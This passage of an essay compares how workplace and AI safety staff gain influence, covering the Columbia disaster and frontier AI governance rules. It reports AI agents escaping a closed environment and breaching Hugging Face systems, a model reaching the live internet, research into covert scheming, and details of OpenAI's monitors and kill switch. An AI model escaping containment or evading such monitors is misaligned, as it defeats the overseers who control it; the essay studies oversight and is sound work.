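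The third study, *Differences between managers' and safety professionals' perceptions of upwards influence attempts* (Madigan, Way and colleagues, 2022), included the managers themselves. Safety staff used rational persuasion and legitimating most often, and pressure and personal appeals least. The research team told the magazine Safety+Health (*Perceptions of safety pros' upward influence*) that managers and safety staff largely agreed. Both groups considered rational persuasion the most effective tactic and legitimating the least, and both thought that safety knowledge, experience, personal skills and understanding the organisation helped.

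The managers' view is useful because it is almost entirely missing from research on AI ethics staff. But managers may overestimate how much they respond to evidence, because few people like to think they gave in to nagging or to fear of a lawyer. Safety staff keep using legitimating even though they rate it poorly, perhaps out of habit or because citing a rule sometimes gets them a decision when nothing else does.

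Decisions that managers make reluctantly may not last, a problem that Rae and Provan discuss in their podcast episode on influence. A site manager who accepts a rule without believing in it may stop following it when the safety adviser leaves. This worries safety staff who want lasting changes to a crew's daily work. It matters less for a hold on an AI model, which needs to last only until engineers have fixed the flaw, although a reluctant team may fix it badly.

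The three studies by Madigan and others rely on what participants perceived or remembered, and none tested whether the decisions reduced injuries. There is little evidence that safety professionals reduce injuries at all. A literature search reported in the Australian OHS Education Accreditation Board's *The Value Statement for the OHS Professional* (2013) retrieved 58 articles, of which only two gave strong evidence that these professionals add value. The document also identifies the reporting line as a topic for more research, since safety professionals may achieve little with their knowledge if they lack access to senior decision-makers. INSHPO, an international network of safety associations, has published a proposal to compare matched pairs of companies with high and low accident rates to see what difference safety staff make.

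### Indirect influence in a French construction group

Thibault Daudigeos, a management researcher, studied how safety staff get things done at a large French construction company. His paper, *In Their Profession's Service* (2013), is the main subject of Rae and Provan's *How do safety professionals influence?* on The Safety of Work. The 18-month study included 40 interviews with safety staff, senior managers, site managers and workers in eight subsidiaries, followed by 18 more systematic interviews. The second-round participants came from a range of regions, unit sizes and types of construction, and the safety professionals among them had all been in their posts for over a year.

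Much of the safety advisers' influence came from people outside the immediate dispute. They kept in touch with regulators, professional bodies and safety staff at competitors, so they could tell a site manager that other companies already did what they were asking for. Inside the company, they made sure that colleagues saw them with powerful managers. A site manager who believes that a safety adviser can influence the director may agree to a request without the director hearing about it. The director loses less goodwill this way than by intervening in each dispute, but the adviser loses this advantage if someone tests it and the director doesn't help.

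The safety staff also adjusted their arguments to the listener, talking about money to one manager and about rules or morality to another. When they met resistance, they switched to legal risk. They used audits, design reviews and induction training to influence decisions, and controlled how information about incidents moved through the company. They could also influence subcontractors through the company's purchasing power, since a subcontractor who wants the next contract has a reason to comply.

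Some of this influence was close to deception. In one case, a safety professional wanted a site to switch to a more expensive material, although a government report had found no information showing that the existing one was harmful. The safety professional told the site manager only that there was a government report on the existing material's health effects and that the site needed a healthier option, and the manager made the change.

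In the podcast, Rae objects that such tactics can also be used to defend a useless safety procedure, and that people who are good at them may stop changing their minds. He suggests that safety staff admit when the evidence for a request is weak. A manager who has heard them do so will have more reason to listen when they say the evidence is strong. This advice suits AI companies particularly well, because an engineer can often rerun a test and find out whether the lead has exaggerated.

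Daudigeos also found that circumstances limited how well any tactic worked. Safety staff had little influence in units that were short of money. They also had trouble starting anything new where there had been few accidents, but gained a lot of influence where the accident record was poor. A safety professional who prevents accidents may therefore lose the influence needed to prevent more. Rae and Provan note that the paper barely covers how these conditions combine with individual skill, so it remains unclear how much a persuasive adviser can achieve in a profitable unit with a clean record.

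### Earning cooperation through menial work

Ruthanne Huising's *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015) argues that professionals can get cooperation from people of higher status by doing "scut work", which she defines as "physically, socially, or morally difficult or dirty work". According to Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran's *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, lower-status professionals who do this work themselves spend time close to higher-status colleagues, learn about them, and build relationships that eventually lead those colleagues to cooperate.

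For an AI safety lead, scut work might mean cleaning up the logs from a failed test, reading hundreds of disturbing model outputs, or answering a customer's complaint on a weekend. A lead who does this alongside the engineers will learn how they work and which deadlines are firm, and can use that knowledge to make a better request next time. Scut work of this kind differs from the administrative work that Provan and colleagues observed, most of which a safety professional could do alone in an office.

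However, helping managers can make them less attentive to safety. In a 1995 paper, Andrew Hale distinguished three roles that a safety professional can take towards managers. An expert does what managers don't know how to do, a coordinator does what they have no time for, and a controller does what they would probably neglect if left alone. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, Hale's account implies that a coordinator has little influence over how managers plan and design work, and that managers may come to see safety as "someone else's job". Managers may also become evasive with a controller who keeps pointing out their faults.

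Scut work therefore seems most useful when it gives the lead access to decisions, and least useful when it only saves the product team trouble. It also takes time that a small safety team may not have. A lead who spends two days a week on other people's chores is counting on their goodwill lasting until it is needed, which is less certain in a company that reorganises every few months.

Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karunakaran that describes another way to get cooperation from higher-status coworkers. Professionals can call out someone's failure to comply in front of their immediate peers, whereas escalating to a boss may seem unfair to that person, like telling tales. In an AI company, the safety lead could show all the product teams which of them had not run the agreed tests. This would put pressure on a team through colleagues whose opinion it values, but only if those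 colleagues think the tests are worth running.

### Two projects at a fashion company

In the study by Narayanan and colleagues, the people without authority are AI developers, which reverses the usual roles. Between October 2019 and December 2023, the researchers followed an AI team at a large New York fashion company they call Weave. The team grew from ten developers to more than 50. It reported directly to the chief operating officer and had no authority over the employees whose knowledge it needed. One researcher attended its meetings, read its internal messages and went along on store visits.

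In the first project, the developers had to improve the way Weave distributed about 5,000 products a week among some 180 stores. They met the head of the supply chain, who explained that ten employees called allocators made these decisions. The allocators' shared manager emailed each of them with instructions to offer the developers time for interviews, and they did. The allocators were interested in the project because it could change the main part of their jobs. They also worked in similar ways and used the same software, so the developers understood the process after a few meetings. Weave adopted the resulting tool widely.

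The second project was meant to help stores schedule their staff. The finance managers who tracked the stores' payroll costs directed the developers to the store managers, but had no authority over those managers. The roughly 180 store managers reported to 36 district managers, who reported to area and regional managers. The developers sorted the stores into nine groups, picked one store manager from each, and reached only five of the nine. At one store in Los Angeles, they waited nearly half an hour and then spoke only to an assistant manager. Scheduling was a minor task for store managers, who were busy with customers, deliveries and displays. The accounts the developers collected were partial and conflicting, and senior management eventually told the developers to stop.

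The same developers used much the same methods in both projects, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the failure. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to three conditions. In the successful project, it was clear who was in charge of the task, the task was central to the job of the people who did it, and they all did it in roughly the same way. With only two projects, it is impossible to say which condition mattered most. The number of people involved may also have mattered, since it is much easier to interview ten people than 180.

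The developers had no authority, but the allocators' boss did, and the first project depended on him or her telling the allocators to make time. It took skill to find that boss, and the developers were lucky that there was only one. A safety lead who needs information from a model's engineers could similarly start with whoever manages all of them. If the engineers are spread over several departments, though, even a willing vice president may have no authority over most of them.

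The three conditions also suggest which of a safety lead's requests other teams will accept most easily. The engineers who maintain a content filter will probably discuss a flaw in it at length, because the filter is their main job. Getting 20 product teams to keep better records of unusual model behaviour is harder, since each team does it differently and none of them considers it important. But the allocators were helping to build a tool they hoped to use. A launch team that gives the lead damaging information about its model may delay its own launch, so it has less reason to share information freely.

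### Rare harms and engineers who know more

If a construction company has about 200 injuries a year and a new procedure prevents a fifth of them, the drop will probably show in the next year's figures. The safety adviser can then show managers that the advice worked, and managers can find out when it didn't.

The figures may never show whether safety work reduces the risk of severe harm from AI. Suppose a frontier model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a safety team halves that chance. Over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 90 percent without the team's work and about 95 percent with it. Executives will most likely see ten years without one either way, so they can't tell from that record whether the safety team was worth its budget.

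Daudigeos's findings suggest that a safety lead's influence would be weakest when there have been no accidents. The serious incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 may therefore have increased the influence of frontier safety leads, though any such effect could fade.

Process safety is a better comparison for severe AI risks than the prevention of common injuries, because a refinery can have very few minor injuries and still be at high risk of an explosion. The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and Andrew Hopkins's argument for independent reporting also deal with rare disasters, so they may be more relevant to frontier safety teams than surveys of tactics for preventing common injuries.

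AI companies can partly make up for the lack of accident data by counting failures in tests. In the launch example, the lead can measure how often the model helps with a break-in before and after the fix. This gives the head of product evidence that doesn't depend on anyone being harmed. But the company could also improve the test results without reducing the danger, for example by training the model to refuse the exact requests in the test.

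The other main difference is that an AI safety lead may know less than the person they are trying to influence, which would make rational persuasion a weaker tactic. Workplace safety staff often know more than a site manager about hazards such as chemical exposure. Madigan and colleagues surveyed safety staff and managers, and both groups thought such knowledge helped safety staff exert influence. An engineer who trained an AI model, however, may understand it better than the safety lead does. If the engineer says that a flaw appeared only because of an unusual test setting, the lead may be unable to judge whether this is true.

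The lead therefore often needs the engineers' knowledge as well as their consent, which makes the fashion company a useful parallel. One allocator there struggled to explain why he overrode the software's forecasts, and described his reason as a feeling that came with experience. Engineers may have similar hunches about a model that they have never written down, and a lead who asks only for documents will miss them.

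Still, engineers don't know everything about the models they build. Testers can find behaviour that surprises the people who trained the model, and a safety lead may have seen the same flaw in five earlier models while the engineers worked on only one. The lead can bring this knowledge to the argument, but how much it helps depends partly on whether the engineers would rather hear about the problem before or after the launch.

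The review by Provan and colleagues includes frontline workers among a safety professional's possible allies. A building worker who could fall from a scaffold has a reason to support the safety adviser, and can do so on the spot. The people whom an AI model might harm are mostly outside the company and usually don't know that anyone is arguing about the model's launch, so an AI safety lead has to find allies among colleagues who bear little of the risk.

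## Company documents: reviews, vetoes and the right to stop work

A safety lead with few allies can still cite a written rule if the company has one that gives safety staff a part in the decision. Developers of the most capable AI models publish such rules in frontier safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards required for particular capabilities and who decides. OpenAI's documents describe the decision process step by step.

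### From test results to the chief executive

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a launch decision starts with automated tests. Staff compare the model's scores with levels the company chose beforehand and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold for severe risk, or ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts or tests by outside laboratories.

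If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends the launch, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or recommends stronger safeguards or different launch conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The board of directors may reverse that decision or order a different course.

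In the launch example, suppose the model helps with break-ins well enough to reach OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group might find the safeguards inadequate and recommend the three-week delay. The head of product can't reject this recommendation herself, but she can ask the chief executive to. If the chief executive judges the existing safeguards good enough, the company can launch on time without technically breaking its promise.

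The group cannot get the delay by working slowly either. The framework states that it has no power to "filibuster", because leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and controls the money for carrying out the framework. Members serve one-year terms, so a member who wants another term depends on the executives whose launches the group reviews. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the company said the short terms were meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Short terms may also make informal authority harder to build, because an executive has less reason to honour a burdensome hold to build future trust if the chair who asked for it will soon rotate out, unless she trusts the group as a whole.

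The group does have some powers of its own. It approves the company's descriptions of how a model could lead to severe harm, decides whether unclear cases fall under the framework, and can ask for deeper tests. This division matches Aghion and Tirole's prediction that superiors will delegate the decisions that matter less to them. The right to ask for tests is still valuable. But the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, and argues that it isn't much of a commitment because it leaves the required level of assurance so open. A safety lead who thinks a test is inadequate will therefore find little in the framework to support the objection.

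The group also gains some influence from openness inside the company. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. An executive who rejects the group's advice therefore knows that colleagues may read a summary of it. Any employee can also report a suspected breach of the framework.

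### The board's committee and the law

OpenAI's board oversees these decisions through its Safety and Security Committee. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the authority to halt releases it finds unsafe. Kolter described this power more mildly, saying the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024, which observers saw as making it more independent.

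In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure. The company promised them that safety decisions would come before financial ones. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit that controls the company and may attend all meetings of the for-profit board. An executive can appoint new members to the Safety Advisory Group. The committee's authority is harder to withdraw, because under these agreements OpenAI would have to answer to both states if it sidelined Kolter.

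The committee's weakness is likely to be a lack of information. Its members are outside directors, and Kolter also runs a university department. They can demand reports from leadership, but only if they know there is something to ask about. The Preparedness Framework doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group a right to appeal to the committee when the chief executive rejects its advice. Adding that right would take little effort, and the directors would learn from the appeals which few decisions deserve their time. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy non-profit, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff.

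Legal duties give safety staff another document to cite. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. If a risk is too small or of the wrong kind for one document, a safety lead may therefore be able to cite the other.

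The legal framework does not change who makes the launch decision, because it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details. But it lets the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the general counsel and other executives propose changes to the rules. The legal department runs the process, the board committee sees important changes, and OpenAI publishes the reasons for them within 30 days.

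### The order to halt development

The Preparedness Framework is much stricter about models at its Critical level, which could create an entirely new route to severe harm. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". A safety lead can cite this sentence without having to argue that a particular training run is dangerous. But someone still has to decide that the model is Critical and that the company has not yet specified adequate safeguards.

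Both questions came up in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security requirements for work on Astra. Training and tests that met them could continue, but a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI did not say in the post whether the new requirements were the missing Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

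OpenAI had reason to revise a rule that referred to a standard nobody had written, and it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But the timing shows a weakness in relying on such a rule, because the company can rewrite it just when it has a lot to lose by following it. In Baker and colleagues' model, that is also when a promise to a subordinate fails. A safety lead has the best chance of strengthening the wording earlier, before the rule affects any team's model.

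The framework also lets competitors' releases affect what safety staff can ask for. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. A safety lead can contest whether these conditions are met, but the provision also gives a head of product a legitimate reason to bring up a rival's launch in a safety review.

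### Safety cases and the burden of proof

OpenAI has since added safety reviews between the research stage, internal use and public release. It has also begun to require safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case moves the burden of proof to the launch team. The lead in the launch example would no longer have to show that the model is dangerous, only to find a gap in the team's argument, for example that the testers tried single requests but never split a request into steps.

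The requirement has grown quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI published initial guidelines that applied only to reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitting that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

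How much this helps safety staff depends on who approves the case. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Under that wording, some determinations could go to neither body. If research managers approve the safety cases for their own training runs, a safety lead can criticise a case but has no say in whether the run goes ahead. A lead with the right to send a case back would be in a much stronger position.

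### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

In August 2026 OpenAI also adopted a rule for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and send anything suspicious to automated investigators that examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

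The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as a model called Sol. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of the Astra model with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work uses to run the models.

The 30-minute rule helps people without rank because it makes pausing the default when nobody is sure whether a run is safe. Suppose a safety engineer gets an alert at three in the morning and needs two hours to understand it. If the company stops runs only on proof of danger, the run continues for those two hours unless the engineer wakes a research director and asks for a favour on weak evidence. Under the 30-minute rule, the research team has to clear the alarm or accept the pause. The engineer can ask a colleague to follow the agreed procedure without outranking anyone or accusing anyone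 of carelessness.

The company also decides in advance what cost it will accept. Suppose the monitors raise 20 such alerts in a month, one of them a real escape, and the teams can clear 12 of the false ones within half an hour. Under the rule, the company then pauses eight runs, seven of them needlessly. At $50,000 per pause, the needless ones cost $350,000. Executives can decide calmly whether catching one escape is worth that much, whereas an on-call engineer would have to guess while an impatient research team waited.

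The rule also gives the research team a reason to make its work easy to inspect, because a run with poor records will stay paused for longer. But it gives the team a reason to call alarms false too, and the team is one of the three that judge them. The rule would protect safety staff better if one named person from outside the research team had to agree that an alarm was false. Executives may also respond to frequent pauses by making the detectors less sensitive, so a safety lead should watch who sets the alarm threshold as closely as who responds to the alarms.

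OpenAI tested the new monitoring on records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A pause half an hour after the alert would still have come more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in July, so this test is weaker evidence than detecting a new incident would be.

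In September a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. If the 30-minute rule applied, as it seems to have, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes of the breach. Instead, someone shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff who expect a run to stop automatically may assume, when it doesn't, that it is allowed to continue.

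OpenAI responded with a system called Control Room, which it announced in November 2026. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job can no longer get output from any model. If Control Room breaks down, all jobs lose access to the models until it works again. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains, the research program itself may keep running, so the stop doesn't depend on how the research team wrote its code.

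A safety lead could therefore stop a run without the research team's cooperation, but only if Control Room accepts the lead's instructions. CIOL mentions researchers and monitoring systems as sources of stop orders. The system also doesn't shorten the argument over whether to give the order, and that argument took up most of the time in September.

### One officer at Anthropic, several councils at Google DeepMind

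Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, staff compiled reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the officer together decided whether the model could go ahead. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, of their decision. The officer also had to approve relevant training and deployment decisions, interpret unclear passages of the policy, make sure the work had enough resources, receive employees' reports of violations, and tell the board about serious ones.

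Formally, this officer could delay a launch by withholding approval, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder depends much less on a head of product's goodwill than an ordinary safety lead does. But a chief science officer also wants the company's research to succeed, so he may find it harder to stop a training run than to delay somebody else's product.

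Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, drops the earlier pledge that Anthropic would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The case for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful rivals carry on. Safety staff once had to show only that the safeguards were inadequate, but now colleagues can reply that a competitor is close behind, which safety staff have no special expertise in judging.

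Google DeepMind relied on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company drew up a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, and bodies such as its AGI Safety Council had to review and approve the plan. With a committee, a safety lead does not have to oppose a product chief alone. However, the framework named three possible bodies without specifying which would decide, so a lead could not tell from the text whom to persuade.

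The table compares these rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since, so their columns record the arrangements of 2025.

| | OpenAI, April 2025, with the August 2026 rule | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Staff who compile the capability and safeguard reports | Staff who test the model against alert thresholds |
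| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and sometimes outside experts comment on the reports | No named person or group |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more company councils |
| Who may reverse the decision | Board of directors | No stated procedure, though the board and the trust receive the decision | No stated procedure |
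| Can safety staff stop work? | They can't stop a launch, but OpenAI expects them, with the security and research teams, to pause flagged activity | The officer can withhold approval | Only through a council that withholds approval |

### The argument over a veto

Under these rules, most safety leads still depend on an executive willing to listen. A stronger design would let the head of a safety team, or the chair of a group such as OpenAI's, block a launch or a training run outright. Such a veto would still work if executives stopped listening, which is most likely when a hold is very costly.

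The main objection to a veto is that it may affect who gets the job. Executives can risk appointing an independent and stubborn adviser because they can always overrule that person. If the same post comes with a veto, they may prefer someone more agreeable. The right comparison is then between an independent adviser without a veto and a compliant official with one.

Suppose ten planned launches have dangerous flaws. An independent adviser without a veto identifies eight of them and persuades the chief executive to delay four. The company then replaces the adviser with a more compliant lead, who has a veto but understands the models less well and blocks only three. The company is now less safe, even though the post has more power. If it had given the veto to the independent adviser, that person could have blocked all eight.

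Supporters of a veto can reply that executives already have reason to choose agreeable advisers, because even advice can embarrass an executive who ignores it. OpenAI's leadership, for example, appoints the whole Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. Supporters can also propose that the board, rather than the people whom the veto would constrain, choose the safety lead for a fixed term and reserve the right to dismiss them. But directors who want a fast launch can choose a compliant lead too.

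Critics can also argue that a lead who doesn't bear the consequences of delays would use a veto too often. A time limit would reduce this problem. For instance, the lead's block on a launch could lapse after ten days unless the board committee confirmed it. The lead would then have to gather evidence quickly, and the committee would hear about every serious dispute. In the launch example, ten days would be enough for outside testers to check whether the model helps with break-ins. A product team could still try to wait out the ten days, so the lead would need access to the model and its engineers throughout.

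A veto might also lead product teams to treat safety as the lead's problem, or to tell the lead less. Requiring two approvals, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did, answers part of this objection because the chief executive also remains responsible for the decision. But it doesn't make engineers more willing to share bad news with someone who can block their work. Companies could keep some safety staff in a purely advisory role, so that engineers can consult them before a problem becomes a formal matter.

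No company has tested these designs against each other. The selection argument is plausible, but it holds only if executives choose the safety lead and can foresee how a candidate will behave. A short, reviewable veto held by a board-appointed lead seems to keep most of the benefit while giving executives less opportunity and less reason to pick a weak lead.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

People who don't work for the company can support a safety lead without any right to decide. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff would examine its models and safeguards from within. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi sets out the terms:

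| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that one run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with no public results on models that only employees use |
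| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

If a safety lead and the research team give the chief executive opposite advice, and an outside assessor such as Apollo Research independently finds the same flaw as the lead, the chief executive has more reason to believe the lead. Publishing the finding makes it riskier to ignore the lead, because customers and regulators will learn about the flaw. Assessors who disagree with the lead can also help, by exposing a false alarm before the company loses three weeks to it.

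The assessors get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring records. But this falls well short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. The assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's project is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed, though a second project on monitoring may follow.

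An assessor can confirm that a model misbehaves, but will have trouble confirming that an executive knew about it and overruled the safety lead. Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. These terms protect the published reports, but they work better for evidence from a computer than for accounts of meetings.

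Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with an outside organisation, and Mowshowitz thinks this could discourage others whether or not the dismissals were justified. All three criticised the new terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all. The three have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their point about access.

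OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first project with about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That information may be the most useful addition for safety leads, because an assessor could use it to begin to see whether warnings change what the company does.

### Evidence that the rules leave out

OpenAI's published rules let the chief executive reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but they don't show how often this has happened. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often anyone has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms. Calvin said the committee's commitments could be "a really big deal" or could "just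 be the words on paper", and that outsiders did not yet know which.

Publishing the number of rejected recommendations would help, but it could mislead. If the chief executive has accepted all of the group's last 20 recommendations, the group may have a lot of authority, or it may have learned what the chief executive will accept and stopped asking for more. To tell which, an outsider would need to see what the testers first wanted, what the group recommended after talking to executives, and whether the chief executive ever waited for a safeguard that leadership had argued against. OpenAI has promised to document the group's reasoning, so some of this record should exist inside the company, and the embedded assessors could ask for it if a later agreement allowed them to.

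## Accident inquiries and reorganisations: to whom safety staff should report

A company has to decide who may stop a launch and who manages the safety staff who assess it. Embedded safety staff work inside the team or department they assess. They attend its meetings, hear of plans early and can suggest changes while these are still easy to make. But the head of that department usually sets their goals and pay, so they depend on someone whose work they may have to criticise.

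An independent reporting line is a chain of managers for safety staff that does not pass through the people they assess. It might run from a safety engineer to a head of safety and then to the chief executive or the board. Staff in such a line risk less when they object. However, a research team may tell them about a plan only when the rules require it, which may leave them a week to learn what a colleague embedded in the team picked up over months.

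### Three requests for photographs of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission* (2011), a case study for the agency's managers, the foam was up to 27 inches long and moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Three groups of engineers then tried unsuccessfully to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit. On 1 February, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

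The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what happened to each request. The head of a photo analysis group made the first to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, who contacted the military five days later. Engineers at the main contractor made the second through one of their managers, and it reached Lambert Austin, who was responsible for integrating the shuttle's systems. Austin phoned a military liaison office but said he was only gathering information.

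The third request came from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who were analysing the strike. Rodney Rocha, one of the team's two chairs, emailed his managers in NASA's engineering directorate to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. The team asked through the directorate largely because the mission's managers had taken little part in the team's work. Those managers then saw the request as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed.

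Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight. Hale and Austin had both contacted the military without asking her first. When she found out, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and they all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the investigators obtained, Ham said NASA couldn't do anything about the damage even if it saw some. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could show.

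The Debris Assessment Team learned that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the investigators later asked what this meant, most team members shrugged. The engineers wanted images to assess the damage, but they first had to show that the damage was serious. The investigators concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, because an organisation doing something so dangerous should have to show that the activity is safe. A safety lead would face the same problem if the head of product required proof that a model was dangerous before agreeing to more testing.

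Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to try to get the images through another channel. Rocha declined, since shuttle managers would still have had to agree.

The managers who refused also had a launch schedule to keep. Ham was due to help manage the next shuttle launch, and NASA's rules required it to resolve any serious problem from one mission before the next. If the foam had endangered Columbia, NASA might have had to delay that launch and a space station module planned for February 2004. The investigators found that most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned the next flight rather than the one in orbit.

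### Why NASA's safety staff said so little

Safety staff took part in the Debris Assessment Team and the Mission Management Team, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found them largely silent. The board attributed their silence to a lack of resources and expertise independent of the shuttle programme. The programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety offices at NASA's centres, so it paid the people who were supposed to check it. At the Johnson Space Center, one official had safety roles for the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

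NASA had been told before that its safety staff were not independent enough. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency, led by an associate administrator who would report to the head of NASA. NASA set up the office but didn't give its leader direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere continued to depend on other programmes and centres for money. Government auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990. In 1999, a review team that NASA had appointed reported that the safety organisation was still not independent enough.

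NASA already had an independent reporting line at the top, but the engineers still didn't get the pictures they had requested. On the day NASA cancelled the request, a manager in the headquarters safety office called two other safety officials about it. One, at Johnson, thought the strike was of a familiar kind. The other, Bryan O'Connor, the associate administrator for safety, said he would defer to shuttle management. O'Connor did not work for the shuttle programme, but his organisation couldn't do its own detailed analysis of the strike.

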